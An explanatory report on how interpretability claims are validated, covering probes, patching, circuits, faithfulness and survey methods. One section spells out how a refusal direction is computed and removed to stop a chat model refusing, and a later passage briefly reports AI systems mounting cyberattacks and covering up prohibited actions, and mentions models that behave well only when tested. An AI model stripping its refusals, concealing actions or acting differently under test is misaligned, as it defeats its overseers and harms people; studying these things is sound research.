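# How often interpretability claims in machine learning papers are validated

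## What interpretability papers claim

Interpretability research tries to explain why machine learning models behave as they do. The models are mostly neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose settings (the weights) come from training on large amounts of data. A researcher with a copy of a network can read every weight and every activation (an intermediate number computed between input and output). But there may be billions of these numbers, and listing them does not explain why a chatbot refused a request. Interpretability papers offer shorter explanations, such as a highlighted image or a diagram of a few components. An interpretability claim is a statement that a method, feature or component explains some behaviour of the model.

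An interpretability claim can look right but be wrong. Validating it means reporting a test whose result could have contradicted it. A few plausible examples do not qualify, because an author can nearly always find some. Which tests are fair depends on what the paper claims, and interpretability papers make several different kinds of claim, often in the same words.

### What the methods produce

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by its influence on one output. For a picture, the scores form a heat map, or saliency map. Many versions compute a gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes slightly. SHAP, a popular alternative, uses a formula from game theory to split the credit for an output among the input's features. The split depends on a baseline that the analyst chooses. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability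 Claims to Generalise*, point out that gradient methods measure sensitivity at a single input, even if an author draws a general conclusion from the map.

Attention maps take almost no extra work to produce, because they plot weights that the model already computes. Language models contain attention heads, components that use these weights to control how much each word (strictly, each token) draws on the others. The plot looks much like a saliency map, and authors have often read it the same way, as showing which words mattered.

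A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a model f that maps an input x to an output, and a probe g that learns to predict some property z from f_l(x), the model's activations at layer l. For example, the model might classify texts as positive or negative while the probe predicts each word's part of speech. The result is the probe's accuracy at predicting z, which is measured without using the model's own predictions.

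A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained on a model's activations. It learns to represent them as combinations of features, with only a few active at a time, and to rebuild the original activations from those few. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is active and name it, for instance "deception". The training objective rewards accurate rebuilding and few active features. Joshi and colleagues note that many different sets of features can meet this objective about equally well.

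Probes and autoencoders only read the network. Activation patching interferes with it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the recipe:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, say "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in".
2. Run the model on the first and save its activations.
3. Run it on the second, but overwrite one activation with the saved one.
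4. See whether the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeat for the other components of interest.

The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. If the experiment uses an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt instead of the Louvre prompt, patching locates where the model handles language and may entirely miss where it recalls the city.

Researchers can use many patches together to find a circuit, a small set of connected components that they hold responsible for a behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a much-discussed circuit in 2023 to explain how the language model GPT-2 Small completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary".

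Chain-of-thought explanations don't require access to the model's internals. The model writes out steps in ordinary language before its answer, and the reader takes those steps as the reasons for the answer.

### One refusal, four claims

A paper may use these outputs to claim that some information is present in the network, that a component affects the output, that a component or circuit is the mechanism behind a behaviour, or that an explanation helps a person. These claims are easy to confuse, and a single experiment can show how.

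Chat models refuse many harmful requests. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that a simple edit to a model's activations could largely stop these refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the finding and describes the procedure. Researchers average the activations at one point in the network over a few dozen requests that call for refusal, do the same for harmless requests, and subtract the second average from the first. They scale the difference to length one, which gives a direction r. To remove r from an activation x, they replace x with x − (x·r)r. To add it, they use x + αr, where α sets the strength. Removing r makes the model refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse even harmless ones.

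An author could write this up in any of four ways:

- Refusal is decodable from the activations at this layer.
- Removing this direction makes the model refuse less often.
- This direction is the model's refusal mechanism.
- Knowing about this direction helps a safety team foresee when the model will refuse.

The sentence about removal describes what the experiment measured. The claim "decodable" also requires a check that the direction separates prompts that weren't used to find it. That check can fail badly. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious requests were nearly perfect on data like their training data but missed most of the malicious prompts in two unfamiliar benchmarks.

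Calling a direction the "mechanism" of refusal is a much stronger claim. It implies that the model uses the direction when nobody is intervening, and probably also that nothing else does the same job. Joad and colleagues found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, but steering along any of them raised refusals in almost the same way, so that effect can't identify one of them as the mechanism. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) further complicates the claim by showing that adding one such direction changed the vocabulary of some refusals while the model continued to refuse.

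The experiment did not involve a safety team or any other people. An engineer who only wants fewer refusals can use the edit as it is, but removing the direction does not show whether an explanation in terms of directions lets anyone predict the model's behaviour.

### The causal ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged questions about cause on a ladder with three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one level is not enough by itself to answer a question on the next. Joshi and colleagues also use refusal as their running example.

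Claims at the level of association rest on observing the model without intervening on it. Let h be the activations at some layer, and let y record whether the model refuses. If p(y | h) differs from p(y), then h carries information about refusal, which supports the claim "refusal is decodable from this layer". It does not support "this layer computes refusal", because an earlier layer may encode something else that drives both the activations and the refusal. Probes provide evidence at this level, and Joshi and colleagues also place saliency maps and sparse autoencoder features here.

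At the level of intervention, the researcher sets h to a chosen value h̃, runs the rest of the computation, and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y). The "do" means that the researcher set the value instead of waiting for it to occur. A difference justifies the claim that changing the activations here changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will persist under a new jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into complying). Patching is an intervention of this kind. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, says a successful patch shows that the activation was sufficient for the behaviour only "in the target context".

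A counterfactual claim concerns one particular event. Suppose a model complied with a jailbreak prompt x₀, with activations h₀. One counterfactual claim about that run is that a specific change to h₀ would have made the model refuse x₀. The claim does not extend to other prompts without further assumptions. Pearl's procedure for evaluating counterfactuals has three steps: infer the background conditions behind what happened, change the variable of interest, and work out the result while holding those conditions fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching performs only the second step, and that most claims in the field that sound counterfactual are actually interventional.

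*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the network as the causal model, with the activations as its variables. On that view, rerunning the network on the same input with one activation changed and all randomness held fixed arguably answers the counterfactual about that activation. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to answer, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. Testing that requires first knowing which activations amount to recognition, which is usually what is in dispute.

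The right level on the ladder does not guarantee a unique answer either. Several pathways in a network may each be enough to produce a behaviour, in which case a successful intervention finds one of them. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) discuss identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a measured effect to single out the proposed explanation. For patching, one such condition is that the patch does not activate a dormant parallel pathway to the same output.

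*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) reports that a few attention heads in the language model Qwen failed a test of whether they select the operation in clock-time arithmetic, despite several results suggesting that they do. Switching off the heads damaged this arithmetic, their activations contained readable information about the task, and restoring the leading head's activation repaired most of the damage. But moving the heads' state from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt did not transfer addition. The addition answer became more probable, but a control patch that involved no change of operation raised its probability even more.

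The claim that an explanation helps a person is also causal, but the system under study is the person. A test of this claim would vary what the person sees and measure what they then understand or decide.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can help or persuade people and still misdescribe the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. A text generator trained on human-written explanations tends to produce plausible ones, but nothing in that training makes them reflect the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge could see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend alongside a convincing but false account of how the model reached it.

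Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights the words that supposedly mattered to a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they rely on those answers and make better decisions. The tool is useful even though its highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. They therefore advise against treating either human ratings or users' performance as evidence of faithfulness.

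In practice, faithfulness and plausibility may go together to some extent. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) compared a faithfulness score for model-written explanations with plausibility ratings from another model, GPT-4o, and found a positive correlation on both of its datasets, though the sample was small. This is weak support for trusting a chain of thought, since *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which such explanations often failed to match the computation.

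Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so on some inputs it will not match what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no strictly faithful explanation will ever be found, and they call for measuring how faithful an explanation is instead of classifying it as faithful or unfaithful.

### What "mechanistic" means

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on presenting reasons for a model's outputs, usually to users or developers. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) hold that an explanation has value only if the people who receive it can understand it and act on it. Their broad list of XAI methods includes saliency maps, sparse autoencoders, chain-of-thought explanations and the analysis of internal computations. But they mainly criticise methods that promise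 to be useful to someone, and exempt work on model internals whose main goal is scientific understanding. Much of mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by its internal components and computations, has that goal.

Researchers disagree about what "mechanistic" means. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes four uses. The narrowest requires research to discover causal mechanisms that lead from input to output through the network's internal representations. Their example is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding an earlier "A" and what came after it. A broader technical use covers any description of a model's internals, including those from probes. The other two uses are cultural and refer either to work from a community with roots in AI safety or to interpretability research as a whole. Chris Olah,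 then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, research under that label rarely referred to causality by 2024.

Joshi and colleagues hold more firmly to the causal meaning. In their view, anyone who writes that a circuit "computes" a function or that a feature "controls" a capability is making a causal claim, whatever the field calls itself. The choice of meaning affects how many papers count as having unsupported claims. A mechanistic paper that reports only probe results has not supported its central claim under the narrow, causal meaning. Under the broad meaning, the same paper may have met its goal of describing some activations, and it needs no intervention.

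### Why the claim and the test come first

Researchers disagree about whether attention maps explain predictions because the claim was left vague. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights frequently did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could yield the same prediction. They concluded that standard attention does not meaningfully explain predictions. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that this depends on the definition of explanation. They proposed four tests, and the alternative weights did poorly on one of them. Recording whether attention passed therefore requires choosing a definition before looking at the results.

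The share of interpretability papers that validate their claims depends on which claims and which tests are counted. In one set of recent conference papers, Moshkovitz and colleagues found that more than half claimed to evaluate faithfulness, while about one in nine included a user study. Lin and Liu looked for a section stating the identification assumptions and found none in any paper they audited, although most of the ten they read most closely relied on some validation metric for causal support. A single paper can claim to evaluate faithfulness without including a user study or a section on its identification assumptions.

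## What counts as a causal or behavioural test

A causal test changes something in a model or its input and measures whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation implies. A behavioural test checks whether the explanation helps a person or a program predict, correct or control what the model does on new cases. Each test can refute only some claims. For example, switching off an attention head can refute the claim that a model's behaviour depends on that head, but it doesn't test whether a diagram of the head would help an engineer.

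### Ablation and patching

Ablation means removing a component's contribution and rerunning the model. Researchers usually overwrite the component's activation with zero, or with its average over many prompts. Suppose a paper claims that a model needs a certain attention head to recall which city a monument is in. If the model still recalls the city without the head, the claim is false for the prompts tested. The model may still normally use the head, because another component may have compensated for its removal. McGrath and colleagues found such compensation in language models in 2023 and called it the hydra effect.

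Ablation can also exaggerate a component's importance. If an activation is never zero in ordinary use, setting it to zero gives later layers an input unlike any in training, and the output may break for that reason alone. Patching carries a similar risk. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that altering the prompt in a poorly chosen way can push activations outside their usual range and produce spurious scores.

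The patching recipe in the previous section copied an activation from a run on "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" and looked for a shift from "Rome" towards "Paris". To score the shift, the researcher picks an output metric F. A common choice uses logits, the raw scores that a language model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. Here F would be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The patching score of a component k is the metric after patching minus the metric before:

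Δ_F(k) = F(Colosseum run with k patched) − F(Colosseum run)

In an invented example, F is −4 on the Colosseum prompt and +4 on the Louvre prompt. Patching one head raises F to −1, a score of 3. Patching a second head instead raises F only to −3.5, a score of 0.5. The first head closes 3 of the 8 points between the prompts, but the model would still answer "Rome". A score near zero would have refuted the claim that the first head can shift the answer by itself.

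Lan and colleagues point out that the choice between logits and probabilities can reverse the ranking of components. Averaging over prompts can cause this. Suppose a model only ever chooses between two answers and is tested on two prompts. Head 1 raises F from −6 to −3 on the first prompt and does nothing on the second. Head 2 does nothing on the first and raises F from −1 to +1 on the second. Head 1 has the higher average effect in logits (1.5 against 1). But going from −6 to −3 raises the probability of the answer from about 0.2% to 5%, while going from −1 to +1 raises it from about 27% to 73%, so head 2 has a much higher average effect in probabilities. An author who tries both metrics and reports only the more favourable one weakens the test.

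### Necessity, sufficiency and minimality

The direction of copying determines which claim a patch can refute. Copying a component's value from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run tests whether the component is sufficient to produce "Paris". Copying in the other direction tests necessity, as ablation does, by checking whether the model can still answer "Paris" without the component's usual value.

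A component can pass one of these tests and fail the other. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* analyses a tiny network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. A useful comparison is a variant whose output is 1 only if both A and B are 1.

| Network | Set A to 0 when the input is 1 | Set A to 1 when the input is 0 |
|---|---|---|
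| Output is "A or B" | Output stays 1, so A is not necessary | Output becomes 1, so A is sufficient |
| Output is "A and B" | Output falls to 0, so A is necessary | Output stays 0, so A is not sufficient |

A researcher who only ablates single nodes would wrongly conclude that neither node matters in the "or" network. A researcher who only patches single nodes into the other run would make the same mistake about the "and" network. A paper that calls something "the mechanism" therefore needs to report tests in both directions.

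Joshi and colleagues use a stricter standard for necessity, treating it as the counterfactual claim that the model would have answered a particular prompt differently without the component. If an ablation lowers accuracy from 90% to 60% over a dataset, the component matters on average, but the model still answers most of the prompts correctly without it. Anyone making this claim about a single prompt must also say what stays fixed, for instance whether other components are allowed to compensate.

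Circuits raise the further problem of how much to include. To test a circuit, researchers typically ablate everything outside it and compare what remains with the full model. Write F_D(M, C) for the mismatch between the model M and the circuit C over a dataset D, so that higher values are worse. A small mismatch supports the claim that the circuit can produce the behaviour by itself. The whole network would pass that test trivially, so there is also a minimality condition: for every component k in C,

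F_D(M, C without k) > F_D(M, C).

Removing any component must make the match worse. If removing one does not, that refutes the claim that every part of the circuit is needed.

The "or" network is a case where the minimality criterion fails. In this example, the input equals 1 half the time, and mismatch is the share of inputs on which the circuit's output differs from the network's.

| Nodes kept in the circuit | Mismatch in ordinary use | Mismatch when A is set to 1 | Mismatch when B is set to 1 |
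|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In ordinary use, three circuits match the network perfectly: A alone, B alone, and both nodes together. Each single-node circuit is minimal. The circuit with both nodes is not, because either node can be removed without loss, even though it is the only complete description of how the network works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that no simplicity criterion can distinguish A alone from B alone here if it treats the two nodes alike. The interventions in the last two columns do distinguish the circuits. Setting A to 1 forces the network's output to 1, which a circuit without A can't reproduce. Only the circuit with both nodes matches the network under both interventions.

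This was easy because the network has two nodes and its wiring is known. In a large language model, backup pathways may operate only on some prompts, and finding interventions that expose them is an open problem.

### Prediction, steering and practical tasks

In forward simulation, a person studies explanations of a model and then predicts its outputs on new inputs. This tests whether people can learn from the explanations how the model produces its outputs. If their predictions are no better than chance, the explanations have failed, at least for those people and in that format. The task must be one that people can't solve from what they already know. For example, predicting that a good image classifier will label a photograph of a cat "cat" doesn't test a heat map, because people can predict that without one.

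Researchers often give a language model, instead of a person, a written description of a sparse autoencoder feature and measure how well it predicts which new texts will activate the feature. Joshi and colleagues accept this as evidence that the description separates activating texts from others. But the test doesn't measure how the feature affects the output of the model being studied, so it can't refute a claim about what that model does.

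Steering tests the claim that a direction or feature controls a behaviour. The researcher adds the direction to the activations, or turns the feature up or down, and checks whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives a small example. The researchers wrote 129 questions with two possible answers each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly. When they prefaced each question with a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. They proposed that features for detecting harm interact with a refusal feature, which draws the model's attention heads away from the correct answer. Turning down that one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

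Turning down the refusal feature could have left accuracy at 48%, which would have counted heavily against the explanation, so this was a real test, though Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. The recovery in accuracy supports the claim that the feature contributes to the wrong answers. It is weaker evidence for the route through the attention heads, because turning down the feature might restore the answers by some other path.

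As with the refusal direction, showing that a direction controls a behaviour doesn't show that it is the model's own representation of a concept. To support that stronger claim, Joshi and colleagues would want the effect to carry over to other kinds of text, leave unrelated behaviour unchanged and, ideally, combine sensibly with other interventions.

The last kind of behavioural test checks whether an explanation helps people succeed at a practical task, such as finding a model's errors or learning something from the model. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which concepts that researchers extracted from a chess-playing network improved the play of grandmasters. A fair test needs a comparison with people who do the same task without the explanation, or with help that is easier to produce. Such a test can refute the claim that the explanation is useful for that task, but it can't establish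 faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighting tool illustrates.

### Does a more correct explanation help people?

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed a widely used scheme in 2017 that sorts evaluations by how close they come to real use. It has three levels:

- Application-grounded evaluation has domain experts use the explanations in a real task.
- Human-grounded evaluation has people do a simplified task, such as forward simulation.
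- Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and relies on a functional metric, a score that a program computes.

Many functional metrics are meant to measure correctness, also called faithfulness. Some are causal tests on the input: they blank out the parts that a heat map ranks highest and record how quickly the model's prediction gets worse. Others measure how much the highlighted area overlaps with a region known to matter. The two kinds of metric can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

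Authors often assume that an explanation with a higher correctness score is better for users. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in an experiment with 200 people. Earlier studies had compared heat maps from different methods and found no clear link between correctness and understanding, but the heat maps also differed in appearance and complexity, so those studies could not isolate the effect of correctness.

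Baer and colleagues built their test from scratch so that they could set exactly how correct each explanation was. Each participant saw a jagged curve of 200 points and had to predict whether an AI would label it Class A or Class B. The class depended on one stretch of 30 points, which contained an added peak for A and an added valley for B. The "AI" was this rule, not a trained model. The rest of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the relevant stretch did not stand out. A heat map highlighted part of the curve. In one group the highlight covered the relevant stretch exactly, and in three other groups the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped.

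Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it. Guessing would give 50%.

| Overlap with the relevant stretch | Participants | Mean accuracy | Participants who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. Between 70% and 55%, the researchers could rule out a further loss of 10 points or more.

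Baer and colleagues think these results point to a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which explanations stop helping. A steady decline would fit the results about as well. Accuracy fell nearly as much from 100% to 85% (6.6 points) as from 85% to 70% (8.1 points). At 70%, the group was already within five points of guessing, so its accuracy could not fall much further.

Even with perfect heat maps, participants split into a group that predicted well and a group that stayed near chance. Of the 23 who got at least 80% right, only 12 could describe the rule, while nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words, but predicting well can't show that they had the right account of the AI. Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. At 55% overlap, where accuracy was close to guessing,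 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% with perfect heat maps.

The experiment is good evidence that a large loss of correctness can ruin an explanation for users, and that full correctness doesn't guarantee understanding. It is weaker evidence about the metrics that papers usually report, because it set only one kind of correctness by hand, for one simple rule. No group saw the curves without a heat map, so we can't tell whether the poor heat maps were just useless or drew people away from the right place.

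### A probe on a random network

Some results meet the definition of a test but still seem to show nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time did not correct for the large number of comparisons, and it found brain regions that apparently responded to the emotions in the pictures.

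The paper reports an equivalent result for BERT, a language model that researchers have probed extensively. The experiment used 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and a BERT with random weights, which had never learned anything from text. A probe trained on the model's activations for some of these sentences could tell positive from negative sentences better than chance, including on sentences held back from its training.

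The likely reason is that random weights transform the input but preserve information about which words it contains. A sentence with "dreadful" in it still produces different activations from one with "superb", and the probe learns the difference from its labels. The probe's accuracy therefore shows that sentiment is decodable from these activations, even though the network cannot have *learned* to represent sentiment, since its weights are random. A paper that tests only whether sentiment is decodable has not validated the claim that its network learned to represent it.

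The remedy is a randomised-network control. Researchers run the same method on the trained network and on B copies with random weights, and score each result with the same statistic T, such as the probe's accuracy. They then calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high as the trained network's) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under the conventional 0.05 threshold, so the control need not take much compute.

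With 100 random copies and 1,000 sentences, the probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin. However, no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks, though the later layers showed a rising trend. For parts of speech, only the middle layers stayed above the control. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the input word vectors, and the control separates what the layers add from what they pass along.

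Some claims hold up against a control. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small language model, Pythia-160M. This time the control kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. Probes on the word vectors alone reached an R² of about 0.45 (1 is perfect prediction), which fell to about 0.38 for probes on the output of the random layers. Probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than those on the random layers. So the word vectors already held some of the geographic information, and the trained layers added to it.

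Researchers can also randomise a single block of the network to see what that block contributes, or shuffle the labels to see how much a probe can memorise. The random-network control is useful well beyond probing, because researchers have also obtained plausible saliency maps and sparse autoencoder features from random networks. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this control "a low bar". Beating it shows that training affected what the method finds, but not that the model uses what the probe reads.

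### A patch that works by accident

Interventions can fail in a similar way. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described an illusion in subspace patching, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along one or a few chosen directions. The patch can change the model's behaviour as the researcher expected, but do so by switching on a pathway that the model wasn't using.

For example, suppose a network takes an input x and computes three internal numbers, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x. Its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. The input affects the output only through h₃. Although h₁ also holds the input, it has no effect on the output. Changing h₂ would change the output, but the network always sets it to zero.

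Now suppose a researcher believes that the network stores its input along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. To test this, the researcher patches that direction from a run with input 3 into a run with input 1:

1. The run with input 1 has internal numbers (1, 0, 1) and output 1.
2. The run with input 3 has internal numbers (3, 0, 3) and output 3.
3. Replacing the part along the chosen direction adds 1 to both h₁ and h₂, which gives (2, 1, 1).
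4. The output is now 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

The output moved from 1 to 3, as the hypothesis predicted, but h₃, which alone determines the output in ordinary use, never changed. The difference in h₁ changed h₂, which happened to move the output in the predicted direction.

A further patch shows that the result was an accident. If the researcher replaces both h₁ and h₂ completely, the numbers become (3, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1. The direction lies in the plane that this patch replaces, so it is very unlikely to be where the network stores its input. The original patch is still a causal test, and it correctly showed that intervening along this direction changes the output. The mistake was to infer that the network uses the direction when nobody intervenes.

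### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu generalise from cases like this in an argument they sum up as "Validation is not identification". It has roughly four steps:

1. Words such as "circuit" and "mediator" make a causal claim, namely that this component brings about the behaviour.
2. An experiment supports that claim only if certain identification assumptions hold.
3. The scores that papers usually report as validation don't test those assumptions, and can be high when the assumptions are false.
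4. So a good score does not by itself support the causal claim. The author must also state the assumptions and give readers some means of judging them.

The disagreement over causal wording described earlier complicates the first step. Lin and Liu allow the looser usage and don't require a paper that frames its findings descriptively to list causal assumptions.

For the second step, they list assumptions for each method. Activation patching requires that the circuit includes every causal pathway, that patching doesn't wake a dormant one, and that the metric captures the behaviour in question. The other methods have their own, and the third step matches them to the scores in common use. (Causal abstraction, in the third row, means aligning parts of a network with the variables of a simpler algorithm.)

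| What authors report | What it leaves untested | How the claim can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Patching changes the output | The circuit is complete and no dormant pathway wakes up | The effect runs through a parallel pathway |
| Steering a sparse autoencoder feature changes behaviour | The features are the model's own basic units | Another set of features would work as well |
| Activations align with a simple algorithm | The alignment reflects the network's computation | The search procedure found a spurious match |
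| Ablating what a probe found has no effect | The information sits in one place, and the ablation removed all of it | The information is spread over many components |

The toy networks above support the third step for patching and for circuits. Patching produced a perfect effect through the wrong number, and two incomplete circuits matched the network perfectly. But the step holds only for particular scores. In the "or" network, setting A and B to 1 separately tested whether a circuit was complete. In the three-number network, patching the whole plane tested for a dormant pathway. The slogan therefore overstates the gap, because an identification assumption can often be validated by an experiment that could refute it.

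The fourth step leads to Lin and Liu's proposal that authors say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and number their assumptions in the main text. For each core assumption, authors should also give a test, an analysis of what happens if the assumption fails, or a statement of what finding would count against it. The proposal follows econometrics, where economists routinely state the conditions under which an estimate has a causal meaning. Economists still argue about whether those conditions hold, but they know which conditions are in dispute. Stating an assumption doesn't test it, however, so a paper could list all its assumptions, test none of them, and still largely comply with the proposal.

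One objection is that this asks too much of a young field. Researchers don't yet agree on what a feature is, so formal requirements could turn early guesses into rules and discourage exploration. Lin and Liu reply that they impose no particular causal framework and only want authors to state the assumptions their experiments already rely on. They concede that such sections could become boilerplate and suggest that reviewers look for substance.

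Lan and colleagues partly sympathise with the objection. They think it was good for mechanistic interpretability to start out "free-form and flexible", and they want any guidelines to be minimal and open to revision. But they think the field now has enough experience to begin setting standards. As an example of the harm in waiting, they describe two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism behind the same behaviour. A third paper was needed to show that both were partly right, and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a sensible compromise by exempting exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses, provided that the results aren't presented as established mechanisms.

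### Usefulness as the test

Some researchers doubt that identifying the true mechanism is the right goal. On this pragmatic view, the test of an explanation is whether it helps solve a problem that someone cares about. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to this approach over the previous year. The team now tries to work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. A talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes using proxy tasks, which stand in for the eventual goal and can be tested on today's models.

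There is a good case for testing interpretability methods on tasks, such as catching a model in a lie, whose outcomes the methods' designers don't control. A sparse autoencoder can have low reconstruction error and readable features while revealing little about how the model works, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. Such tasks also allow a comparison with simple alternatives, which may work better.

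Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes the team's historical aim as understanding neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now puts more weight on research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside work that describes model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

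One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is that AI systems have done things that call for investigation, including cyberattacks on real people and attempts to cover up prohibited actions.

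This change of priorities does not settle whether usefulness can replace causal evidence. For some tasks, an explanation has to be faithful to be useful. Developers investigating why a model attacked someone's computer, for example, need to find out what drove the decision, because a plausible but false explanation might lead them to fix the wrong thing.

Joshi and colleagues object more generally that success on a proxy task matters only if it carries over to the real goal, and that a method can succeed on the proxy for reasons that don't carry over. A probe for deception, for example, might detect some feature of the test prompts that happens to accompany deception there. They cite findings that probes built on sparse autoencoders fail on data unlike their training data, and that edits to a model's stored facts can revert when someone rephrases the question. Before expecting a method to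 succeed elsewhere, a researcher has to rule out other explanations for its success on the proxy, which Joshi and colleagues see as the identification problem again.

A pragmatist could answer that researchers should test probes on more varied prompts, including unfamiliar ones, which they can do without a theory of what a probe has found. Joshi and colleagues accept that methods that work may be enough for exploration. They also grant that guarantees from causal theory depend on assumptions that may not hold once a model is in use, so their own approach also needs checking against new data.

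The disagreement matters most when the real goal can't be tested. A company can try a hallucination detector on thousands of fresh conversations and measure how often it fails, but nobody can do this for a detector meant to catch a future model that behaves well whenever its inputs look like a test. Any proxy for that situation relies on a guess about how such a model would work, so the value of a good score depends on how accurate the guess is.

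## How to measure and check the share of validated claims

A statement such as "40% of interpretability papers validate their explanations" depends on how the researchers who counted defined a test, which papers they chose, how much of each they read, and how they settled doubtful cases.

### Counting papers or counting claims

If ten papers each make four claims and test one of them, every paper has validated something, but only 25% of the claims have been tested.

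Most surveys count papers, which are easy to list. Counting claims answers the question more directly, but it requires deciding where one claim ends and the next begins. Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 mechanistic interpretability papers for a pilot study of whether causal wording matches the evidence. Seven language models then classified the claims independently. Every model received the same list, so the results show how consistently models classify a given claim, but not whether they would have picked out the same claims from a paper.

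### Finding the papers

The sampling frame is the set of papers from which researchers draw a count and over which they take the percentage. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, describe how they assembled theirs from twelve computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020:

1. They searched a bibliography for titles containing words that begin with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret", and found 606 papers.
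2. They removed workshop papers, tutorials and similar items, which left 494.
3. They kept original work that introduces, applies or evaluates a method for explaining a model, which left 361.
4. For their statistics on how authors evaluate new methods, they kept only the 312 papers that introduce one.

The choice of conferences affects the measured share of validated claims. The list has no conference on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Moshkovitz and colleagues make the same point about their own, similar sampling frame.

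The search words also affect recall, the share of relevant papers that a query finds. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced the popular attribution method integrated gradients, appeared at one of the twelve conferences in 2017, but the search would have missed it because of its title. Adding words such as "attribution" and "circuit" would raise recall but also return more irrelevant papers to remove by hand.

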